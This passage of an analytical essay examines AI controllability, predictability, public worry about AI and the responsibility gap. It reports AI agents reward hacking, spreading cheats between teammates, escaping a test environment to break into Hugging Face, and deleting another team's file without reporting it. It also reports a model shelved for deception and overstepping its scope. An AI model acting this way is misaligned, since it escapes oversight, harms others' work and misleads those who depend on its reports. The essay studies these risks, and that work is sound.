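Prediction and steering are also matters of degree. The bank can predict and adjust how its model treats applicants as a group without knowing how it will treat a particular applicant.

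Different people often hold different kinds of control over the same machine. The vendor can retrain the lending model, the bank can switch it off, and a regulator can forbid it, but the loan officer can do none of these. Fischer thinks the only control responsibility requires is guidance control, which is closest to steering. A bank that could only switch its model off would be more like a train passenger within reach of the emergency brake than like Fischer's driver.

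### Behaviour that nobody specified

Machine learning first weakens people's ability to predict what a machine will do, because nobody writes the rule that a trained model applies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton describe a tool that the software company Epic supplied to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied in part on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so it had partly learned to detect cases that doctors had already spotted.

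*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes a simpler case. Researchers trained a program to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the old spot. Going to the coin and going to the spot had earned the same reward in training, so the training record didn't show which of the two the program had learned.

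Animal trainers have long had the problem that rewards can teach something other than what the trainer intends. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten taught a horse called Hans to answer sums by tapping a hoof, and rewarded it for correct answers. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in 1907 that Hans usually failed when the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of sight. The horse had learned to stop tapping when the questioner's posture changed very slightly at the right number. Von Osten completely controlled the rewards, but he sincerely and mistakenly believed that he was teaching arithmetic.

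Learned behaviour that nobody specified is therefore much older than AI, but nobody could install copies of Hans in hundreds of hospitals.

### Speed

A machine can also do damage before anyone works out how to stop it. The standard example involves no machine learning. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital started using new software for sending orders to the stock market. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which investigated, a technician had copied the new code to only seven of the firm's eight servers. The eighth still held a routine that the firm had stopped using years before, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched that routine on.

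When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without recording that it had already filled them. In about 45 minutes, the firm traded 397 million shares while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but the firm had not set these up as alerts and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers fail in the same way.

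Programmers had written every line of this software, and Knight Capital could have switched it off at any point, but it didn't have time to find out what was wrong and what to switch off. The remedy for this kind of failure is to decide in advance when a machine must stop, as people do when they fit an electrical fuse. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that regulators did something similar after the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when share prices plunged within minutes and automated trading is thought to have played a part. Exchanges now have circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically.

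AI agents that write and run code raise the same problem, but an automatic shutoff is harder to design for them. A market circuit breaker halts trading when prices fall by a set amount, but no equally simple measure shows when an agent has misunderstood its task.

### Interaction between systems

Knight Capital's old routine was harmless until new code happened to reuse its signal. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow explained why he thought accidents of this sort were unavoidable in some technologies. He asked whether a system's parts interact in complex ways, so that small failures can combine in a sequence that nobody planned for and that operators cannot see as it happens. He also asked whether the parts are tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows quickly from the one before, with little slack and few chances to pause.

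A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department seldom spreads to another. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel indicated that it had closed. The light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Other readings suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

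Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. He doubted that better management could prevent them. Operators of a complex system must be free to improvise when something unexpected happens, but tight coupling requires everyone to follow central instructions immediately. No organisation can fully provide both. Extra safety devices may not help either, since each one adds parts that can interact. He recommended abandoning nuclear power, which amounts to using collective control where the other kinds are too weak.

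Other researchers objected that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and credited constant training, backup systems and a habit of reporting small errors. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because he gave no exact measure of complexity or coupling. His distinction between the two still matters for AI. The inside of a neural network is about as complex as anything people have made, but how tightly it is coupled to the world depends on how people use it. The coupling is loose if a chatbot drafts a letter that a clerk reads the next morning, and tight if one agent's output goes straight to another agent that acts on it.

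Bengio and colleagues warn that errors can spread between agents that work together, and that agents built on the same model may fail in the same way at the same time. In February 2026 they had little evidence of such failures in real use. Later that year, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) showed how one kind of failure can spread, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Some cheated by passing an automatic check without properly doing the task.

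In the first round, 33 per cent of agents cheated when the record was empty and they were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. The effect carried over to new problems. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

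People in offices also pick up bad habits from each other. But a manager would expect a public reprimand to discourage the rest of the staff, whereas in Vaid's experiments rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from copying it once they had seen it. In Perrow's terms, the shared record couples the agents, so keeping rejected work out of the record might loosen the coupling.

### Machines that people cannot afford to stop

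Some things are hard to stop because they make copies of themselves. In 1952 a retired French physician, Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, infected two rabbits with the myxoma virus to rid his walled estate of rabbits. Within about two years the virus had killed roughly 90 per cent of the wild rabbits in France. Armand-Delille had correctly predicted what the virus would do to a rabbit, but once it spread beyond the estate he could not steer or stop it. Computer worms also spread by copying themselves.

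AI models have not reached this point. Bengio and colleagues found that models could not reliably copy themselves to new computers and keep running there. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, likewise judged that AI systems were becoming more able to undermine human control but could not yet escape it altogether.

A more ordinary obstacle is that people come to depend on a machine too much to switch it off. Governments could have let the largest banks fail in 2008 but rescued many of them, because too many people relied on them. People depend on electricity grids in the same way, and may come to depend on AI if workers lose the skills to do without it. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, clinicians became about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of working with AI. If the bank in the lending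 case dismisses its experienced loan officers, it can no longer go back to the old scorecard in an afternoon. The Singapore Consensus counts this passive surrender as a way of losing control, alongside cases in which an AI system actively undermines it.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the timing problem that dependence creates. A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car. A British royal commission in the early twentieth century thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. It could hardly have foreseen traffic jams, suburbs and air pollution, and by the time these appeared, whole cities depended on driving.

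Since early predictions will often be wrong, Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that are cheap to correct later and keeping alternatives available, as a way to keep some control. A bank could follow this advice by continuing to train loan officers and having them decide a share of cases without the model. This costs money every year and shows no benefit until something goes wrong, so a bank under pressure to cut costs is unlikely to do it unless a regulator insists.

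### The older claim that technology escapes control

Some writers have argued that modern technology as a whole is out of control in the collective sense. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the best-known case in 1954, in a book translated into English as *The Technological Society*. He used "technique" to mean any method chosen for its efficiency, including methods of administration and advertising. He argued that once a more efficient method exists, people who refuse it lose out to those who adopt it, so in practice nobody has a choice. New methods also create problems that call for further methods. Ellul therefore called technique autonomous, although people carry out every step of it.

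In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner described technological "drift", in which many separate decisions add up to a result that nobody chose, and "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the tools they have. A bank shows reverse adaptation if it starts to define a good borrower as someone its model can score. Winner also read *Frankenstein* as a story in which the disaster comes from the inventor's refusal to look after what he has made. On this reading, people lose control through neglect, which they can correct.

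Ellul's claim is too strong as a general law. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though industry had found them very useful. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a public backlash severely held back nuclear power in many countries. But the competitive pressure Ellul described is real and easy to see in AI. In September 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Each of them could slow down their own company, but presumably they asked for a general slowdown because a company that slows down alone expects its competitors to overtake it.

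### Goal-directed action that departs from instructions

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions, often with software tools. A person tells it what to achieve and leaves it to find the means. Sometimes it finds a shortcut that scores well without achieving what the person wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. In an early case, a program trained to win a boat-racing game learned to circle one area, hitting the same targets over and over for points, and never finished the race.

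Older machines pursued goals only in a limited sense. A thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. Some torpedoes in the Second World War homed in on the noise of a ship's propellers, and German submarine crews had to dive and keep quiet after firing one in case it turned back towards them. Such a torpedo could home in on the wrong target, but it could not find any way to sink a ship other than the one its designers had built in.

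Before AI, no machine departed from its instructions by working out a method that its makers had not thought of. The best comparisons are with animals and organisations. A trainer who wants a dog never to steal food may be satisfied when the dog has only learned not to steal while someone is watching. In 2016 American regulators found that employees of the bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened perhaps two million accounts that customers had not authorised. The bank's managers wanted more business and had set the targets to measure it, but employees used the unauthorised accounts to meet them.

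Managers can imagine what a clerk with an impossible quota will be tempted to do, because they have had quotas themselves, and the clerk knows that fraud can lead to dismissal or prison. Neither of these safeguards carries over to AI agents. These agents combine some of a clerk's ability to find loopholes with software's speed and capacity to be copied, a combination that no earlier technology or institution had.

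### The case that fear of uncontrolled AI is confused

In *AI Anxiety*, the computer ethicist Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio argue that most talk of AI escaping control rests on mistakes. The first is what they call sociotechnical blindness, which means overlooking the people and institutions that build, run and use a technology. A program by itself is only lines of code, and it has effects only as part of a sociotechnical system that includes those people and institutions. A trading program matters because there is a stock exchange, with companies behind the shares and people who want to make money. Johnson and Verdicchio compare imagining AI running the world without people to imagining trading programs that keep a stock exchange going after everyone has lost interest in money.

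Johnson and Verdicchio also accuse alarmists of confusing two meanings of autonomy. A machine may be called autonomous because it moves in response to its sensors, as a robot vacuum cleaner does, or because its programmer cannot know its exact output in advance. Human autonomy is the capacity to choose and act that makes people answerable to rules. The two see this confusion in a scenario by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a chess-playing robot resists being unplugged, then kills and robs banks, because doing so helps it play more chess. They reply that for the robot to kill with a knife, someone would have had to give it arms, sensors and software capable of handling one, or at least the tools to acquire such skills.

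The remaining mistake is to treat a frightening future as the inevitable result of technical progress, when people would have to make many decisions about funding, design and use along the way. In *Reframing AI Discourse*, the journal version of their argument, Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) worry that public fear may hold back AI research. But they accept that AI without adequate limits can get out of human control, and that turning it off will be more disruptive the more people depend on it. They would like people to be anxious about those who decide when a system has been tested enough.

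Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They expect AI to become far more capable than it was in 2025, but they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. A very capable system has little power if people give it little access. They therefore put less trust in training AI to have the right goals than in limiting its power. Engineers can give a system only the permissions its task requires, make its actions reversible, monitor it, and have it switch to a safe state when it malfunctions. Many of these methods come from older fields such as cybersecurity. Narayanan and Kapoor consider having a person approve every action an extreme form of control, because the person often ends up approving actions without properly reviewing them.

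Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that businesses would put a dangerously misguided system in charge of anything important. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it more consequential work. Narayanan and Kapoor describe deception by AI as an important engineering problem. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes disaster by acting against its users' or developers' intentions, a "speculative" risk. By this they mean that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, and that further research could help settle this.

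### What agents have done

Bengio and colleagues take the catastrophic possibility more seriously. In their review, they define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. For this to happen, the systems would need the ability to undermine control and a tendency to use it, and people would have to deploy them where they had the opportunity. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is, and Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that the systems of the time posed no immediate risk of it. Kapoor was one of the review's writers and Narayanan was a senior adviser. The review does not necessarily represent the views of either, but their involvement suggests that the two sides agree on much of the evidence.

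Much of the newer evidence concerns less dramatic behaviour, in which an agent exceeds its instructions or cheats at a task. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all its tests of what models can do. In its cybersecurity tests, all five models it examined sometimes used shortcuts or forbidden actions. The highest rate was 14.1 per cent, for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

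Some of this behaviour affected the world outside the test. In July a group of OpenAI agents got out of a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA recounts the incident in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The following month Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

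In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model planned for October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, notes that it did worse than its predecessor both at staying within its authorised scope and at reporting what it had done. OpenAI's engineers had evidently failed to steer the model as they intended. But they found this out by testing, and the company could still withhold the model.

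The widest comparison between models comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and averaging each model's results over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one result, in which an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

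| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

If a company gave agents 10,000 such tasks a day, the best model would cheat on about 80 of them and the worst on about 6,280. The rates in everyday work could be quite different, since they depend on how often a task offers a tempting shortcut, which nobody has measured well. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, on the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts, of which 17 per cent involve destructive actions. It rates 41 per cent of the incidents as doing no real damage and 3 per cent as causing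 severe harm. But the reports are unverified and were sorted by a language model, and the collection doesn't show how many tasks went well.

### What remains of the sceptical case

Johnson and Verdicchio are right that people are always involved, and the new evidence strengthens their point. Someone gave the agent in Gray Swan's scenario permission to delete files, and people at OpenAI decided not to sell GPT-6.1 Astra. That decision also shows that no particular model is inevitable. But people can be involved without being able to predict or steer what they have made. OpenAI's staff chose the training without choosing the deception that came with it. Matthias had this kind of case in mind when he argued that the makers of learning machines lose control of them.

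Their question about the knife is also less convincing now, because it assumes that a machine can do a particular kind of harm only if someone equips it for that harm. Companies now give agents general tools, such as the ability to write programs and use the internet, because these tools make agents useful. An agent can use the same tools to delete a colleague's work, without anyone giving it a special tool for that.

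The distinction between human and machine autonomy holds fully, but it is less reassuring than Johnson and Verdicchio suggest. The homing torpedo had no free will, but the submarine crew were still wise to dive. Bengio and colleagues define abilities such as deception entirely by a system's outputs and their effects, and take no view on whether AI has experiences. An AI agent's false report of its work can mislead its user whether or not the agent intends anything by it.

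The evidence so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that deception is an engineering problem. Cheating rates range from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent, which suggests that developers can do a great deal to reduce deception. Older methods of control would help too. The deleted file would have been safe if the agent had lacked permission to touch other teams' work, or if deletion had been reversible.

The claim that businesses will weed out badly behaved systems looks weaker, because weeding them out depends on accurate test results and cheating makes those results less accurate. Models that cheat in more than half of Gray Swan's runs are already on the market. A robot that steals paperclips is easy to catch, but a cheating agent's work often passes the customer's checks, so the customer may give the agent more important work.

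The sceptics' doubts about catastrophe are harder to assess. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review, found only weak support for catastrophic scenarios. It attributed this to immature testing methods and warned against concluding that the risk is low. The evidence from 2026 shows that agents regularly exceed their instructions in small ways and occasionally in serious ones, but not that any system could stop people from regaining control.

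Much of the disagreement is about whether limits on AI's access will stay in place. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes their claim that controlling AI is enough, without also giving it the right goals. Limits on access work only while people maintain them, and an agent is more useful with wide access. Bengio and colleagues expect companies to feel pressure to cut back on such limits when the limits are costly or slow to develop. If companies do cut back, people will have given up control through a series of commercial decisions, much as Johnson and Verdicchio feared.

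## Whether opacity and lack of control explain public worry about AI

Johnson and Verdicchio attribute anxiety about AI to confusion, including a tendency to forget the people behind the machines. They came to this view by examining other people's arguments. Psychologists have instead studied fear of technology by asking members of the public to rate many hazards, then looking for what the frightening ones have in common.

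### Dread and the unknown

In the late 1970s Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, on nine scales. The scales included whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether those exposed know about it, whether they can control it, and how much dread it arouses. This approach became known as the psychometric method, and Slovic reviewed a decade of results in *Perception of risk* (1987).

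The researchers averaged the answers to give each hazard one score on each scale. They then used factor analysis, a statistical technique that combines scales that rise and fall together into a single dimension. People saw most of the hazards they thought uncontrollable as dreadful, deadly and potentially catastrophic too, and Slovic called this combination dread. A separate dimension, the unknown, covered hazards that were new, hard to observe, slow to cause harm, and poorly understood by science or by the people exposed.

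Nuclear power scored high on both dread and the unknown. Genetic engineering scored high mainly on the unknown and nerve gas mainly on dread, while bicycles scored low on both. Dread scores predicted how risky people thought a hazard was, and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it, much better than unknown scores did.

Loss of control and opacity, the two features that supposedly set AI apart, correspond only loosely to dread and the unknown, respectively. Raters judged whether the person exposed to a risk could control it, which is separate from whether engineers can steer a model. A refused loan applicant, for example, has no control over either a neural network or a simple scorecard. Similarly, the scales for the unknown measure whether people know the risk, and people can know aspirin's side effects without knowing how it works.

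A high dread score also does not show that lack of control causes people's fear. They may fear a nuclear accident because it could kill thousands, and that fear may lead them to call it uncontrollable.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff repeated the exercise in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (2024), using 1,004 hazards, including AI and nuclear energy. About 1,500 people rated how risky the hazards were, and another 2,360 rated them on nine scales like the original ones. The main dimension again resembled dread, and its correlation with riskiness was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. The unknown dimension replicated less well, because ratings of hazards as new or unknown were tied at least as closely to the dread dimension as to the second one. Hussain and colleagues finished collecting ratings in October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, so their raters had a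 rather different technology in mind when they thought of AI.

Together the nine scales predicted 82 per cent of the variation in riskiness. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, a long-standing critic of the method, argues in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* that it leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained, and that novelty matters little. The two findings are compatible, because Hussain and colleagues predicted averages, which hide disagreements between people. The scales may explain why people on average think nuclear energy is riskier than cycling, but not why some people fear AI and others don't.

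### How people rate different uses of AI

"Artificial intelligence" is also a very broad category to rate. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) divided it into 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years. They asked 1,100 people, chosen to resemble the German population, to rate 15 statements each. The table gives some of the average ratings, on scales from −100 to +100.

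| In ten years, AI … | Likely to happen | Risky | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 68 | −27 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | 57 | −24 |
| destroys many jobs | 46 | 49 | −14 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | 42 | −29 |
| decides who gets an important financial loan | 36 | 42 | −13 |
| independently drives automobiles | 69 | 36 | 22 |
| explains its decisions | 0 | 11 | 16 |

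Loss of human control had the eighth-highest risk rating of all 71 statements, above the destruction of jobs. When participants had to choose one main aim for the governance of AI, 45 per cent chose human control and supervision and 13 per cent chose transparency. Germans in this survey evidently cared a good deal more about control than about opacity. They thought AI that explains its decisions would be only mildly useful, about half as useful as AI that makes medical diagnoses.

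These are quick reactions, as Brauner and colleagues acknowledge. Participants rated the destruction of humanity about as risky as automated lending, which makes little sense unless they thought it unlikely. The survey also does not show why participants disliked the idea of uncontrolled AI. They might have been thinking of lost jobs, criminals or a machine that ignores orders.

### What the polls ask

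Large American polls show that worry about AI is widespread. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use, while 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. Most adults also think AI is advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63 per cent in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71 per cent in early May. In September, a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling institute, found 64 per cent (Labow, 2026). None of these questions covers people's reasons.

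In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But about as many said the same of protecting workers, and respondents could call every aim very important. Someone might also want human control mainly to save jobs. So although the poll is good evidence that people want control, it only weakly supports the claim that losing it is what worries them most.

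In June 2026, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 people whether they worried about losing control over decisions that affect their lives because of AI. While 48 per cent said they did, 60 per cent said they were anxious about the rise of AI. So at least a fifth of the anxious people, or 12 per cent of the sample, did not have this worry about control. Other concerns were more common, with 72 per cent saying AI would reduce job opportunities and 73 per cent saying it threatened human connection and authentic relationships. Gallup (2026) similarly found that 79 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 per cent in 2025.

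Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), a survey of more than 10,000 Americans, reports that two thirds did not trust AI to be safe. The main reasons they gave in their own words were that it produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can misuse it, and that there is too little control and regulation. People raise lack of control without prompting, although those who mention it together with regulation may be thinking of companies as much as machines. The inability to explain AI's decisions is not among the main reasons.

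Fear of AI escaping human control seems to be a smaller part of public worry. In experiments with British and American participants, University of Zurich researchers found that most were more concerned about AI's immediate risks than about a future in which it threatens humanity. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk had the least potential in every demographic group. People can believe a message without being mobilised by it, so this second study is better evidence of which messages would work in a campaign than of what people fear.

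### Job loss, distrust and familiarity

To find out whether opacity and lack of control each contribute to worry, researchers would need to ask the same people how opaque and how controllable they think AI is. They would also need to ask about fear of job loss, distrust of companies and familiarity with AI. They could then check whether people who see AI as more opaque worry more than people who gave similar answers to the rest of these questions. The surveys discussed here do not do this.

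*The social anatomy of AI anxiety* (Uğur and Dursun, 2025) comes closest to testing whether opacity and lack of control explain public worry about AI. Uğur and Dursun surveyed 1,151 adults through mailing lists, social media and printed forms, and tried to predict general anxiety about AI while adjusting for age, gender, marital status, employment and use of AI. The two strongest predictors were worry about surveillance, control or misuse, and a feeling that society overlooks AI's risks and biases. They call the latter "sociotechnical blindness", although Johnson and Verdicchio meant something different by the phrase. People who were confident that they could understand and use AI tools were less anxious.

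This seems to support both explanations, but only weakly. The scale that mentions control combines fear that people will lose control of AI with fear that others will use AI to control them. People who are confident with AI tools may not think AI is transparent, since they can use a chatbot skilfully while knowing that nobody can explain its answers. It is also unsurprising that people with specific worries about AI are anxious about AI in general.

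Where researchers have measured how well people feel they understand AI, it is only weakly related to how much risk they perceive. Brauner and colleagues measured "AI readiness", which combines understanding of AI with confidence in using it. After adjusting for age, gender and general readiness for technology, a difference of one standard deviation in AI readiness went with a difference of only a tenth of a standard deviation in perceived risk. All four factors together explained about 6 per cent of the variation in perceived risk between people.

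Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a larger American survey of 5,154 adults questioned in the summer of 2026, points to the same conclusion. Of daily AI users, 82 per cent said they understood the basics of how it works, compared with 59 per cent of all adults. Yet 48 per cent of daily users were worried about AI, almost the same as the 50 per cent of all adults. If feeling that they don't understand AI were a major reason people worry about it, we would expect daily users to worry noticeably less. Daily users' confidence was largely misplaced, since they judged only 49 per cent of a set of statements about AI correctly, compared with an average of 48 per cent for all adults.

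Familiarity with AI has no consistent effect on worry about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 34 per cent of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 47 per cent of light users and 46 per cent of non-users. In Uğur and Dursun's sample, by contrast, people who used AI were slightly more anxious than those who did not. Using AI may reassure some people, but those who already like it are also more likely to use it. Others use it because their job requires it, as 31 per cent of the employed people in the Rutgers survey said theirs did.

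Distrust of companies is harder to assess. Brauner and colleagues cite an analysis of Chinese social media posts about medical AI, which found that distrust of the companies involved was one of the main concerns behind negative views. In *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence*, Krieger, Bouder and Wibral reviewed 64 studies and identified trust, familiarity and privacy as key influences on how risky people think AI is. They also noted a lack of systematic research on how these perceptions form. Distrust could easily be mistaken for a concern about control, because a person who distrusts a bank has good reason to want somebody else to supervise its lending model.

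The evidence that lack of control explains public worry about AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that opacity does. People rate lack of control as a high risk, put control near the top of their demands on government and mention the issue without prompting, but they seldom name opacity as a reason for their worry. However, no result here separates worry about control from worries about jobs and companies.

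### From correlation to cause, and from fear to danger

A survey cannot establish what causes worry about AI, however much it measures. People who already fear AI may conclude that it must be uncontrollable, or something else, such as alarming news reports, may cause both the fear and the belief. Experiments can provide better evidence because researchers can change what people know or control and measure whether their worry changes.

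In 2021 Romain Cadario, Chiara Longoni and Carey Morewedge found in experiments that people were more reluctant to rely on a medical algorithm than on a doctor, partly because they thought they understood the doctor's decisions better. This understanding was largely an illusion, which participants noticed when they had to explain how a doctor decides. A brief explanation of the algorithm made people more willing to use it. Control had a similar effect in a 2018 study by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues. Participants were considerably more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

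These experiments suggest that opacity and lack of control affect people's attitudes. But they measured willingness to use a tool for one task, and someone can happily use a skin-cancer app while worrying about what AI will do to society. They also show that even a short explanation can change people's minds. Since the explanation doesn't make the algorithm more accurate, a company could make customers less uneasy without making its product safer.

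Public fear is an equally poor guide to how dangerous a technology is. In the early psychometric studies, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 hazards, while experts ranked it twentieth. Yet the members also estimated that nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list. They were worried about the exceptional year in which a reactor failed. Whether they worried too much depends on how likely such a failure was, which engineers can investigate but opinion surveys can't measure.

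Fewer than one in ten people in the Rutgers survey would let AI make the final decision on a loan without human supervision. This reluctance may be justified, but finding out would require comparing a model's mistakes with those of loan officers, and checking whether officers who supervise a model catch its mistakes or merely approve them.

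## The argument that opaque, uncontrolled AI leaves nobody responsible

A bank that reviews its model's decisions may find that it wrongly refused a creditworthy applicant and that everyone involved has an excuse. Nobody would then be to blame for the wrong done to the applicant. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines able to learn would make such cases common. His argument starts with how the makers and users of ordinary machines normally divide responsibility.

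### How an operating manual passes on responsibility

Matthias holds that people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can choose among suitable alternatives. At first only a machine's maker meets these conditions. The maker passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do in response to each action. An operator who follows the manual therefore accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine behaves in a way the manual does not cover, the operator had less control than the manual implied, and responsibility returns to the maker.

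Common knowledge can serve as the manual. Everyone knows what a candle does, so someone who burns down their own house with one is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because candles do not normally explode.

Occasionally nobody is responsible for an accident. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle across Mars during a sandstorm. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is at fault, so society bears the loss, as it does when taxes and insurance spread the cost of accidents. Matthias accepts this outcome for blameless accidents, but he thinks learning machines will cause more and more of them.

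One of his examples is an elevator system in an office tower, with a controller that learns by trial and error to keep waiting times short. One day an executive waits on the 34th floor for half an hour and misses a meeting, at considerable financial cost. The manufacturer can reply that the controller changed its own settings after installation to suit the building's traffic. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible value, but nobody could have used that proof to predict or prevent this wait. The building's managers gave no command that caused it, and the manufacturer could not have warned them about it in a manual.

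### How programmers lose control

Matthias describes the programmer's role as changing gradually from "coder" to "creator of software organisms". A coder writes every statement of a program, so its errors are the coder's own, and the coder can find and fix them. In an expert system, the programmer writes facts and rules, such as rules for diagnosing a faulty engine, and the program works out which rules to apply and in what order. The programmer no longer controls the sequence of steps but can still read and correct every rule.

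A neural network has no readable rules, so the programmer has to infer from tests what it has learned. With reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used in the elevator, test results also go out of date because the system keeps changing while people use it. In genetic programming, which imitates evolution, the computer generates many programs, then keeps and recombines the most successful ones, so in effect it writes the final program itself. Agents act where their makers cannot see them, and a maker may not learn of a fault until much later. Programmers also lose some control to the machine's surroundings, since the behavior of an elevator that learns in use depends on what its passengers do.

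Matthias also argues that a system that learns in use is bound to make mistakes. During a week-long conference on one floor, the best policy may be to keep idle elevators waiting there. The controller can discover this only by trying out policies, some of which will be worse than the old one, and it has to experiment again when the conference ends. Its designers must therefore permit errors, whereas engineers traditionally see an error as a sign of bad work. Matthias is right that learning requires some errors, but designers don't have to permit errors of every size. They could add a fixed rule that no passenger waits more than five minutes and let the controller experiment within that limit.

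The model in the lending case stopped learning before the bank bought it, so its vendor, unlike the elevator's maker, can test the exact version the bank will use. Matthias's point about unavoidable experiments therefore does not apply to this model. The rest of his argument still applies, because the vendor cannot read the model's rules or find all its errors in advance.

### The argument step by step

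Matthias does not number his premises, but his argument comes to this:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough knowledge of it and enough control over it.
2. Nobody can read what a neural network has learned, so its makers cannot find all its errors by inspecting it. (This rests on opacity.)
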